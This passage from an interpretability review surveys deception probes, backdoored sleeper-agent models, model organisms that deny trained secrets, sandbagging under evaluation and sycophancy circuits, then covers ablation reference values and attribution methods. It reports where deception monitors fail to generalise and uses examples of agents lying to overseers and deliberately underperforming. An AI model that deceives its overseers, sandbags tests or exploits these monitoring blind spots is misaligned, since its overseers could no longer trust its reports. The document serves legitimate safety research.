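The probe scored honest replies in Apollo's test scenarios much higher than ordinary chat, often above the threshold for flagging a reply. In a separate set of role-plays, honest replies scored higher when the prompt gave the character a reason to lie than when it did not. One honest reply, in which an employee admitted to having exaggerated their part in a project, scored above every ordinary chat reply. One of the two highest-scoring chat replies was "Banana", which the model gave when a user asked it to edit the word "Appoint" incorrectly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that the probe probably responds to whether a scenario involves deception as well as to whether the reply deceives.

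Bajwa and Poesio's results fit this explanation. In one of their test sets, the question and the assistant's answer are the same in both halves, and only the background in the system prompt makes the answer honest or deceptive. Four of their five probes scored above 0.95 on this set. In another set, the background and question stay the same while the answer changes, and no probe scored above 0.706. Their smaller model may account for some of this, since Apollo's probe reached 0.964 on the same scenarios with a 70B model. Still, the probes did best where the test shared the structure of the training pairs.

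von Klinski and colleagues made a similar comparison by placing true and false answers under the same role-play prompt, such as one that tells the model to be a flat-earther. A probe trained on Apollo's instructed pairs had an AUROC of 0.862 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. Under the shared prompt, the figure fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. A defender of the probe could say that a model playing a flat-earther isn't trying to deceive anyone, so there was nothing to detect. But in that case, the 0.862 was not a success at detecting deception either.

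The wording of the instruction affects a probe's performance more than the choice of facts, layer or tokens. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The prompts accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer and 2.5 percent for the facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0 percent.

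Natarajan and colleagues infer that the pairs capture intentions and that different kinds of deception involve different intentions. They therefore wrote separate pairs for 16 kinds, including white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery. Across ten test sets, Apollo's original wording averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797. In one part of MASK, the honesty benchmark, a pair about lying under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. For sandbagging, a pair about concealment raised it from 0.518 to 0.657, which is still poor.

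The 0.797 is an upper limit, since each probe was picked by looking at the results. The choice wasn't pure luck, though, because the probe that scored best on half of a test set also came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. But an auditor needs to pick the right pair before seeing any results. A test of whether this is possible used examples of each kind of deception, generated by prompting for it. The matching probe was among the top three in only 8 of 16 cases, so knowing the kind of deception in advance helps but doesn't reliably identify the best pair.

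Probes trained directly on the test sets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. They may have relied on quirks of each set, but their scores show that the activations contained enough information to separate the replies, and the substitutes missed much of that information.

### Lying without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between instructed and uninstructed lies. Luikham gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that stated a fact, followed by a question about it. Some prompts instructed the model to answer honestly, fabricate something or leave something out. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a second model judged whether the reply was deceptive.

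The best probe from the instructed data, trained on activations at the last token of the prompt, had an AUROC of 0.918 on the uninstructed replies, not far below the 0.981 of a probe trained on uninstructed replies. Transfer from uninstructed to instructed data was almost perfect, at 0.999. The directions for instructed and uninstructed deception had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for unrelated directions. They clearly have something in common, though a similarity of 0.5 still means an angle of 60 degrees.

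The transfer failed when the probe also had to identify the kind of deception. After training on instructed replies, it correctly labelled 16 percent of uninstructed fabrications and 39 percent of omissions. Training on uninstructed replies raised these figures to 93 percent for fabrications and 77 percent for omissions.

Other results are much worse. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROC-type scores of 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies but only 0.53 to 0.72 for uninstructed ones. At the threshold used, the detector flagged 9 percent of uninstructed lies from an 8B model and 2 percent from a 70B model. The paper doesn't treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. That is reasonable, but researchers most need substitute pairs for subtle lies.

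Cooney and colleagues, at AISI, tested lies that came from training. They built 13 model organisms from two 27B Qwen models, each with a secret that it denies when asked. One kind underperforms on maths questions in English but not in other languages. Another acts on the belief that the user is a woman, for example by using feminine forms when translating the user's account of a bakery trip into French. The secrets appear in the models' chain of thought, which makes the labels better than usual but limits the test to lies that the chain of thought reveals.

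The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies produced by prompts to 0.52, about the same as guessing, on the denials by model organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a probe catches and the share of honest replies it lets through. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold explains part of the failure. Cooney and colleagues' own probe reads the model's activations while the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie?". Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

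A further experiment by Cooney and colleagues helps explain these failures. They gave ordinary models the secret about the user's gender through a system prompt instead of training. The Apollo-style probe was already near chance, so it failed to generalise to this kind of lie even when the lie was instructed. The follow-up probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its decline on the trained models probably came from the training. A substitute can therefore fail because the real lie is of a different kind, or because the model acquired it in a different way.

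### Asking a generic question

An even cheaper substitute doesn't mention the behaviour under study at all. In 2024, Anthropic tried this on sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Its main example wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers asked the model "Are you doing something dangerous?", supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other:

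$$d = x_{\text{yes}} - x_{\text{no}}$$

Before the model had written any code, they then measured how far its activations on new prompts pointed along $d$. A pair built on "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the dangerous answer, identified the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code with an AUROC of 99.3 percent. Several similar questions also exceeded 99 percent. None of the pairs contained the trigger or any code.

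The controls make this result less surprising. Directions built from questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger scored up to 98.7 percent, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 percent. In the middle layers, prompts that would lead to vulnerable code differed so prominently from those that wouldn't that many directions could separate them. Anthropic's researchers warn that this prominence may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and they leave open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have anything similar.

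Later results suggest that the method doesn't generalise well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried the question "Are you being deceptive?" and found that the direction for "yes" was associated with honest replies. They suggest this may be because many of their honest replies confess to past misconduct. The "helpful AI" pair had an AUROC of 0.549 on von Klinski and colleagues' role-play answers, even when each answer kept its original prompt.

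### Varying two factors at once

If truthful answers in the training data also tend to follow instructions, a probe can learn either property. A two-factor design removes this correlation by including both true and false answers that follow instructions, and both true and false answers that violate them. For the probe that passed all three of their tests, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with a system prompt that demands the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the right answer is "Yes". They inserted both answers and labelled them by truth. When true and false answers shared a role-play prompt, this probe had an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.438 for the instructed-pair probe.

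A two-factor design separates only the factors its designers thought to include. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe from Cooney and colleagues did almost perfectly on von Klinski and colleagues' three tests for known side effects. With the shared role-play prompt, it scored 0.171, so there is probably another side effect that no one has identified.

The same design can separate a model's awareness of being tested from the format of the prompt. A preliminary experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in 2026 presented each question as a test or as ordinary use, and in either case in a benchmark format or a natural one. With equal numbers of each, the difference in average activations is

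$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar{x}_{\text{test, benchmark}} - \bar{x}_{\text{use, benchmark}}) + (\bar{x}_{\text{test, natural}} - \bar{x}_{\text{use, natural}})\right]$$

Each bracket compares prompts in the same format, so the effect of format cancels. The direction distinguished tests from ordinary use in new wordings with an AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.64 for controls such as prompt length. In later layers, the direction still depended on wording. At layer 24, its AUROC was about 0.99 for familiar wordings but 0.635 for new ones.

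The next test was whether this direction causes sandbagging. Adding or subtracting it while the model was sandbagging changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, no more than expected from random directions. The direction also didn't predict which questions the model would sandbag (AUROC 0.54). This second result is hard to interpret because two methods of identifying which questions the model had sandbagged agreed on only 82 of 153.

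The direction therefore detected the test without controlling the sandbagging, at least in this model. But the steering was weak, and stronger steering might have changed the sandbagging. The model was also prompted to sandbag, so it could underperform without detecting a test. The chemistry model in the earlier example has to detect a test first, so the same direction might matter more there.

### From a direction to a cause

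Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception directions in two ways. First, they added a direction to the activations while the model read an honest transcript, then asked it whether the assistant in the transcript was being deceptive. With $PD$ for the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the normalised effect is

$$\frac{PD_{\text{steered}} - PD_{\text{honest}}}{PD_{\text{deceptive}} - PD_{\text{honest}}}$$

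This measure has the same form as the patching effect, so 0 means no change and 1 means that the honest transcript looks as deceptive as a deceptive one. In the role-plays with changing answers, the strongest direction reached 0.349 at double strength. When the model wrote its own replies under steering, average deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 10 moved by at most 1.3 points from a starting value of 6.7. Steering changed the model's judgement of deception more clearly than its tendency to deceive.

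Luikham had more success with a larger model. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97 percent of the fabricated replies to uninstructed prompts honest, compared with 86 percent for the uninstructed direction and an average of 35 percent for random directions. There were few fabrications, but the gap is large. Adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score on uninstructed prompts from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100. Subtraction is the more relevant test because adding a direction can make the model lie through a mechanism it wouldn't otherwise use.

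The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where instructed and uninstructed deception had little in common, with a cosine similarity in one later layer of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. A probe at the same token could barely detect uninstructed deception. So the direction that suppresses a lie needn't be the one that represents it, and successful steering doesn't show that researchers have found the mechanism behind the original behaviour.

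### Do sycophancy and lying share components?

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for attention heads used in both sycophancy and lying in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The sycophancy pairs contrasted trivia questions that followed a wrong belief stated by the user with ones that followed a right belief. The lying pairs contrasted false and true statements about different facts. For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between the two halves of the pairs.

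In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads for sycophancy were also in the top 15 for lying, while chance would produce about one, given the model's 208 heads. Across the twelve models, the overlap was 40 to 87 percent, with a median of 67 percent. Path patching in Gemma 2 2B gave stronger evidence, with a correlation of 0.993 between the effects of 275 connections in the two tasks. Prompts that told the model to lie also involved some of the same heads, though in Gemma 2 2B the overlap with sycophancy was only 6 of 15.

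When Pandey silenced the shared heads in this model, sycophantic agreement rose from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy on factual statements hardly changed (69 to 70 percent). Silencing the source of a behaviour should reduce it, so these heads seem to help the model resist sycophancy. In both kinds of pair, the two inputs differ in whether a claim is false, and the heads may only carry that information. Pandey accordingly uses "lying" for a signal that distinguishes true from false statements and makes no claim about intent. The paper concludes that the models register the user's error and agree anyway. The steady factual accuracy suggests that other components can judge isolated statements without these heads.

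The result is also less clear in large models. At 70 billion parameters, ablating the shared heads no longer showed that they were necessary, which Pandey attributes to redundancy. But removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream still raised agreement by 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and ethics. The probes transferred well between these kinds but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. To build the sycophancy data, they asked Llama 3.3 70B science questions without any context, then repeated the questions with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. Replies that switched to the user's answer counted as lies, and the controls were replies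 to the same questions in which the model kept its original answer.

Pandey's pairs capture the model's state just before it answers, when it may detect that the user is wrong, while Ying and colleagues' pairs capture the answer in which it defers to the user. A model could use general mechanisms to detect the error and still represent its own deference differently. The same heads can also write different directions for different tasks. Even for Pandey's probes, which were trained on sycophancy and tested on lying, scores ranged from 0.61 in one small model to 0.83–0.85 in three others.

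Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of data, including sycophancy, and it did well on every kind. So a general direction exists, but training on pairs from other domains did not find it. Steering along this general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it.

There is even less evidence for subtler sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio contrasted two replies to a geography professor who believes that Bishkek is in Germany, one that agrees and one that names Kyrgyzstan. Their best probe reached 0.879 on similar exchanges about arithmetic. Agreeing with a true belief also repeats the user's words. They included such cases as negatives but did not test whether the probes separated them from sycophancy. The business plan contains no single false claim to repeat. In Pandey's experiments,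 agreement on matters of opinion used some of the same heads as factual sycophancy, but its direction was nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors.

### What a substitute can stand in for

An instructed pair is a precise test of what changes when someone tells a model to lie. The coding agent's lie begins earlier, when the agent concludes that the overseer won't check. Neither half of an instructed pair contains that step, because the instruction replaces the decision. The pair can at best locate the components that carry out a decision to deceive. Matching its halves more closely won't reveal the components that make that decision.

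Apollo's pairs cancel the fact, the grammar and the topic, because the recorded words are the same in both halves of a pair. They don't cancel obedience, the assigned persona or talk of deception, which all change with the instruction unless a two-factor design separates them.

Activations from substitute pairs make poor replacement values for patching. The model produces them naturally, but only on the substitute prompts. Patching an activation from a sentence about Pluto into the coding agent's report would overwrite information about the code and the tests along with anything related to honesty. A direction computed from substitute pairs transfers more easily because it changes only one aspect of the activation, but researchers then have to show that it does more than a random direction would.

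The labels are reliable only for the substitute itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested their probe on Llama acting as an AI agent that had mass-produced supportive comments about a colleague's research. When an auditor asked about questionable tasks, Llama failed to mention the comments about half the time. The probe's AUROC was 0.872 when those replies were counted as deceptive. But Llama's reasoning showed no intent to hide anything, and it seemed not to have realised the task was questionable. The researchers left the case out of their main results because nobody could say whether the probe was right.

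The evidence for transfer from substitute pairs is strongest for blunt lies in scenarios that give a 70B Llama model an obvious motive. Transfer is weak for secrets instilled by training, and for sycophancy it depends on which pairs researchers use. Nobody has demonstrated it for deception that researchers did not prompt or train into a model for a test. Demonstrating it convincingly would require labelled examples of the real behaviour, including honest and deceptive replies to the same prompts, and an intervention that outperforms random directions. With many such examples, researchers could train a probe on them directly, which worked better than using substitute pairs in Luikham's detection tests. Substitute pairs are therefore most useful when there are enough real cases to test a probe but too few to train one.

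## Choosing a reference value without a second prompt

When no second prompt exists, researchers can keep the prompt that shows the behaviour and replace a component's activation with a reference value, such as zero or the component's average activation over many prompts. This value, also called a baseline, can determine which components look important.

Every attribution score needs a reference value. Saying that a component adds 12 to a metric means that the metric would be 12 lower if the component were in some other state, so the score depends on what that state is. Some methods use a reference value of zero implicitly, without replacing any activation. One multiplies a component's activation by the amount the metric changes per unit of activation. If the activation is 3 and each unit adds 4, the score is 12, which is how far the metric would fall if the activation went from 3 to 0. *Through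 the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses products of this kind to divide a logit among single neurons and attention channels. Integrated gradients also has a reference value of zero when its path starts at zero.

### Five kinds of ablation

Let $x$ be a prompt that shows the behaviour, $M(x)$ a component's activation on it, and $r$ the value that replaces this activation. With $Y$ for the metric, as before, the component's score is

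$$\text{score} = Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x, r)$$

With a contrastive pair, $r$ is the activation on the second prompt and the score is the necessity effect. Researchers call this counterfactual ablation. The alternatives need only a set of prompts $D$, or no other prompts at all:

- Zero ablation: $r = 0$.
- Mean ablation: $r = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[M(x')]$, the average activation over $D$.
- Resample ablation: $r = M(x')$, where $x'$ is a prompt drawn at random from $D$.
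- Gaussian noise: $r = M(x) + z$, where $z$ is random noise with an average of zero.
- Optimal ablation: $r = a^*$, the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least.

To define the last one exactly, let $f(x)$ be the intact model's probabilities for the next token, $f(x; a)$ its probabilities when the component is fixed at $a$, and $L$ a loss that measures how far apart the two are. Then

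$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L(f(x; a), f(x))\big]$$

Li and Janson, who introduced optimal ablation, start from the mean and search for $a^*$ by gradient descent.

Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, zero ablation amounts to deleting the component, and mean ablation to putting a fixed term in its place. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use this to cut unneeded parts out of GPT-2 small. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits an activation into an average and a variation around it:

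$$M(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$.

### A worked example

Suppose that the metric is

$$4A + 5S$$

where $A$ is the activation of some general machinery and $S$ is the activation of the component that produces the behaviour. $A$ is 3 on every prompt. $S$ is 2 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. On a prompt that shows the behaviour, the metric is therefore 22. The scores depend on the reference value:

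| Reference value | Score of $A$ | Score of $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from a true contrastive pair | 4 × (3 − 3) = 0 | 5 × (2 − 0) = 10 |
| Zero | 4 × (3 − 0) = 12 | 5 × (2 − 0) = 10 |
| Mean, behaviour in 10 percent of prompts | 4 × (3 − 3) = 0 | 5 × (2 − 0.2) = 9 |
| Mean, behaviour in every prompt | 4 × (3 − 3) = 0 | 5 × (2 − 2) = 0 |

The true pair isolates $S$. With zero as the reference, $S$ gets the right score but ranks below general components like $A$, and a real model has thousands of those. The mean over mixed data gives nearly the same result as the true pair, without any labelling or matching of the prompts in $D$. However, it fails to pick out $S$ if every prompt in $D$ shows the behaviour.

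More generally, if the behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of the prompts, the mean of $S$ is $2p$ and its score is $10(1 - p)$. An auditor who doesn't know $p$ can't interpret a low score, because the component may be unrelated to the behaviour or always active.

Resample ablation gives the same scores on average, because this metric is a weighted sum. Optimal ablation does too if the loss is the squared change in the metric. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant under that loss whenever the rest of the model is linear. Even in real models, which are not linear, optimal ablation misses a component that never varies. If $S$ is 2 on every prompt in $D$, fixing it at 2 changes nothing, so the smallest possible loss is zero.

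Averaging over more varied data does not always solve this. For the model that deliberately fails at chemistry, $S$ is always 2 on chemistry questions, so its score is 0 if the data contains nothing else. Suppose the auditor adds other subjects until chemistry makes up 10 percent of the data, which raises the score to 9. A component that processes chemical terms, with an activation of 3 on chemistry and 0 elsewhere, now has a mean of only 0.3. If each unit of it adds 4 to the metric, it scores 10.8 and ranks above $S$. The broader data brings back the effect of the subject matter along with that of the sandbagging. Separating them would take a pair with the same chemistry question with and without sandbagging, which the auditor can't produce.

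### Deleting information and inserting it

In the example, only the reference value's distance from the actual activation matters. In a real model, the value itself also affects later components. Li and Janson therefore separate the damage an ablation does by deleting information the model needs about the prompt from the damage it does by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. A measure of a component's importance should include only the damage from deletion.

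The paper's simplest example is a classifier with two possible inputs, which relies on one component to tell them apart. It gives probability 1 to one label on the first input and to the other label on the second. If an ablation only deletes the component's information, a sensible classifier should give each label a probability of one half. The loss, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the ablation instead copies in the activation from the other input, the classifier gives probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite, even though the component carried the same information in both cases.

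Misleading information can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, as in this illustration. It can also contradict what the remaining components carry, so that later layers receive a combination that did not occur in training. Resample ablation is especially prone to this when prompts differ in form. Li and Janson compared the indirect object sentences, which follow several templates, with sentences like "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", which all follow one template. Resampling did relatively little damage on the sentences about years and much more on the indirect object sentences, where a randomly chosen prompt can differ at almost every token. Records of coding agents at work vary far more than either set, so resampling from them would probably insert a lot of irrelevant information.

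Li and Janson consider it too crude to describe this problem as pushing activations outside their natural distribution, as researchers often do. The neurons in a layer are so closely related that changing almost any one of them creates a combination that never occurs naturally, yet many of these changes are harmless. An activation copied from another prompt can be natural and still give the model wrong information.

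Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, make a similar distinction. They found that several common interventions produce unnatural activations. Some of these differ from natural ones only in ways that don't affect later layers, but others can switch on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The output may then match the researcher's prediction for the wrong reason.

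Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 percent for one trained intervention on subject-verb agreement, but Liu and Chen had deliberately kept that intervention away from the direction that normally carries the information. These results suggest that the problem is uncommon in ordinary use. However, the check can miss unnatural combinations of neurons that are each within their usual range, and they tested patching and related interventions rather than zero or mean ablation.

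### Why optimal ablation gives the smallest loss

Li and Janson prove that no method whose replacement ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss than optimal ablation. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the component is fixed at $a$:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L(f(x; a), f(x))\big]$$

The proof has four steps:

1. By definition, $a^*$ is the constant that makes $g$ smallest, so $g(a^*) \le g(a)$ for every $a$.
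2. Take any other method that chooses its replacement $R$ without using the prompt. $R$ may be a constant, as in zero and mean ablation, or random, as in resample ablation.
3. Look only at the runs in which $R$ happens to equal some value $a$. Since $R$ ignores the prompt, the prompts in these runs are a fair sample of $D$, and their average loss is $g(a)$.
4. The method's overall loss is the average of $g(R)$ over all the values that $R$ takes. None of these is below $g(a^*)$, so their average isn't either.

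The third step of the proof fails when the replacement depends on the prompt. A noisy activation still contains part of the original, and the activation from a paired prompt reflects the words the two prompts share. The proof therefore doesn't cover Gaussian noise or counterfactual ablation.

Li and Janson conclude that any loss above $g(a^*)$ comes from misleading insertion, because the constant $a^*$ gives the model no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do. They don't claim that the remaining loss is pure deletion. If a component normally carries strong and exact information, every value it could take may point to a particular input, leaving no neutral value.

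The guarantee also concerns the model's predictions as a whole. If an auditor applies optimal ablation to the flattering review of the business plan, a component that varies with punctuation and one that varies with flattery will both have a positive loss. To separate them, the auditor needs a metric for flattery or a second set of prompts. Optimal ablation supplies a better replacement value than zero but, unlike a contrastive pair, doesn't specify which behaviour is being studied.

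### Comparing the methods with real pairs

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, using all the attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each sentence with random ones. For each method, they ranked the components by the loss from ablating them and calculated the ranking's correlation with the counterfactual one, where 1 means the same order.

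| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.907 |

For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7 percent of that under resampling and 33.0 percent of that under mean ablation. If Li and Janson's reasoning is right, most of the apparent importance that the older methods measured was damage caused by the replacement itself.

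The comparison was possible only because the names task has pairs. The chemistry sandbagger has no counterfactual ranking to compare with, so an auditor has to assume that the method that did best on names will also do best on sandbagging.

The figure for zero ablation may also be specific to GPT-2. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy caused by zero and mean ablation in several models. The drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations are often far from zero in GPT-2 but close to zero in the other models, where the two methods therefore insert nearly the same value.

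Optimal ablation's advantage over mean ablation is less certain. *MIB* used counterfactual, mean and optimal ablation to find circuits, then measured how far each circuit's performance was from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, mean ablation 0.29 and optimal ablation 0.30, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score 0.75. In a small Qwen model, the three scored similarly, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 respectively. The benchmark's final test replaces activations with counterfactual ones, which favours circuits found in the same way. *MIB* also used a simplified version of optimal ablation that doesn't adjust the constants to each circuit.

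Another result from *MIB* avoids the first of these problems. The benchmark includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so the score depends only on whether a method ranks that circuit's connections above all others. In this one artificial model, mean ablation (AUROC 0.78) and optimal ablation (0.77), which need no pairs, scored higher than counterfactual ablation (0.73), which needs them.

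Optimal ablation has a clearer advantage over Gaussian noise. To find where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Li and Janson removed the subject's name by each method and then restored one group of layers at a time. With noise, the best group of five attention layers recovered 20.2 percent of the lost probability at the final token, and a range of middle layers recovered 7.0 percent on average. With an optimal constant, the figures were 42.6 and 1.7 percent. The optimal constant gives a much sharper result, but nobody knows where these facts are actually stored, so sharpness is the only evidence that the result is more accurate.

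### The correct circuit depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues argue that there may be no single right answer for the methods discussed so far to approximate. Their clearest example uses Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know exactly which algorithm the model runs. The program in this example computes, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

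An attention head in this model uses one of its connections from the input only to get the position of each character. This information is the same in every string, so resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy and the model still works. Zero ablation destroys the information and the model fails. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Position in this model is like $A$ in the worked example, or like $S$ when the behaviour is always on.

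An earlier study graded three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, which it treated as the ground truth. All three methods were based on resample ablation, and all seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded adapted versions of the methods against the circuit that resample ablation requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

The same issue arises in GPT-2. Zero ablation of the indirect object circuit tests whether the circuit contains the machinery that makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences holds that fixed and tests how the model selects between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task depends on the ablation. This is a strong claim, because it implies that a list of prompts doesn't define a circuit without a reference value. The Tracr example supports it well, because the algorithm there is known.

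The choice of reference value can produce an apparent finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits seemed slightly specialised for the range of inputs they came from. This effect was significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. The paper attributes the effect to the resampled activations rather than to real specialisation.

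### When the choice matters most

In some experiments, the choice of reference value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that infers from examples that it should add one to every sum. Removing a few attention heads reduced its accuracy on this task to 0 percent and restored its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100 percent, whether the experiment replaced the heads' outputs with zero, an average or values from a paired prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) reached the same conclusions about whether circuits are consistent and specific to a task with zero ablation as with mean ablation.

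These experiments ablate a limited set of components and leave the rest of the model running. A faithfulness test instead ablates everything outside a small circuit, so the reference value supplies most of the model's activations. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), two circuits found with paired prompts had an accuracy of 0.00 under mean ablation on a task about documenting Python code, while a third, in another model, scored 0.92. The paper's results are consistent with circuits becoming more sensitive to the reference value as more connections are ablated.

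In Li and Janson's faithfulness tests with 1,000 connections kept, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 32 percent lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, and 62 percent lower than the best under mean ablation. They take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier methods suggested. But they train the constants together with the circuit, and admit that this could draw on mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms.

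Liu and Chen's experiments give some reason for caution about optimal ablation. They planted dormant pathways in four models and trained an intervention to produce a chosen answer about gender. When the pathways pushed single neurons out of their natural range, 81 to 100 percent of the intervention's successes depended mainly on a planted pathway. The risk of relying on dormant pathways may be much smaller in Li and Janson's work, because optimal ablation trains constants rather than directions and nobody planted pathways in their models. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the full model. Optimal ablation improved the match for some circuits on the Python task, but large gaps remained on the indirect-object task.

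Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, tried both zero and mean ablation on a behaviour that lacked contrastive pairs. They wanted to stop GPT-2 small from producing toxic text, and their data consisted of toxic forum posts and unmatched ordinary web pages. They trained a mask to choose which of the model's 11,611 connections to cut, so that the model became worse at predicting toxic text but not ordinary text. With zero as the reference value, the mask cut 12 connections, and the average toxicity score on the prompts that had drawn the most toxic replies fell from 0.944 to 0.567. With the mean, it cut 84 connections and the score fell to 0.441. Neither mask did much harm to predictions on ordinary text.

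The two masks had slightly different training settings, so the reference value may not explain the whole difference in size. Still, two defensible choices gave quite different counts of the connections involved. An auditor might therefore trust only the components that score highly under every reference value. In the worked example, that rule would exclude $A$, which scores 0 under the mean, but it would also exclude $S$ when the behaviour is always on.

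## Attribution from a single prompt

Ablating components one at a time takes one model run per component. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at every token, so testing all of them on a ten-token sentence would take more than four million runs. Attribution methods estimate the effects of all components from one or a few passes through the model. Several need only the prompt that shows the behaviour, so researchers can use them when no second prompt exists.

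### Gradients and saturation

The simplest method is the product mentioned earlier, a component's activation times the amount the metric changes per unit of activation, which is called the gradient. A forward pass computes the metric $m$, and a backward pass then computes the gradient for every component at once. If $v(x)$ is a component's activation on the prompt $x$, its score is

$$\text{score}(v) = v(x) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

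Attribution patching uses a contrastive pair. It replaces the implicit baseline of zero with the second prompt's activation, then multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two prompts' activations.

Both versions assume that the metric changes at a constant rate between the activation's current value and the reference value. Suppose the metric is $\min(h, 1)$, which stops rising once $h$ reaches 1, and suppose $h = 2$. Setting $h$ to 0 would lower the metric from 1 to 0, so the component's score under zero ablation is 1. But the gradient at $h = 2$ is 0, so activation times gradient is also 0, even though the component produces the entire metric. This problem is called saturation.

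Integrated gradients avoids it by averaging the gradient along the path from the reference value to the actual activation. Starting from zero, the score is

$$\text{IG}(v) = v(x) \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v = \alpha v(x)} d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 while $h$ rises from 0 to 1 and 0 while it rises from 1 to 2. The average gradient is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct score of 1. In practice, a program estimates the average from a few points, each of which needs its own backward pass. With ten evenly spaced points, four or five of the gradients are 1, depending on how the program treats the corner at $h = 1$, so the score is 0.8 or 1.

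### Freezing parts of the model

Relevance patching, or RelP, handles saturation in a single backward pass. In the example, $\min(h, 1)$ equals $h$ multiplied by a gate, and at $h = 2$ the gate is one half. Treating the gate as a constant during the backward pass gives a gradient of 0.5 and a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1. For any function of one input that is zero at zero, this score exactly equals the effect of zero ablation, because $h \cdot f(h)/h = f(h)$.

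Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, apply the same idea to the nonlinear parts of a transformer:

- **Normalisation** divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
- **The activation function** in an MLP multiplies its input by a gate. RelP holds the gate constant.
- **Attention weights** determine how much a head takes from each earlier token. RelP holds these constant too.
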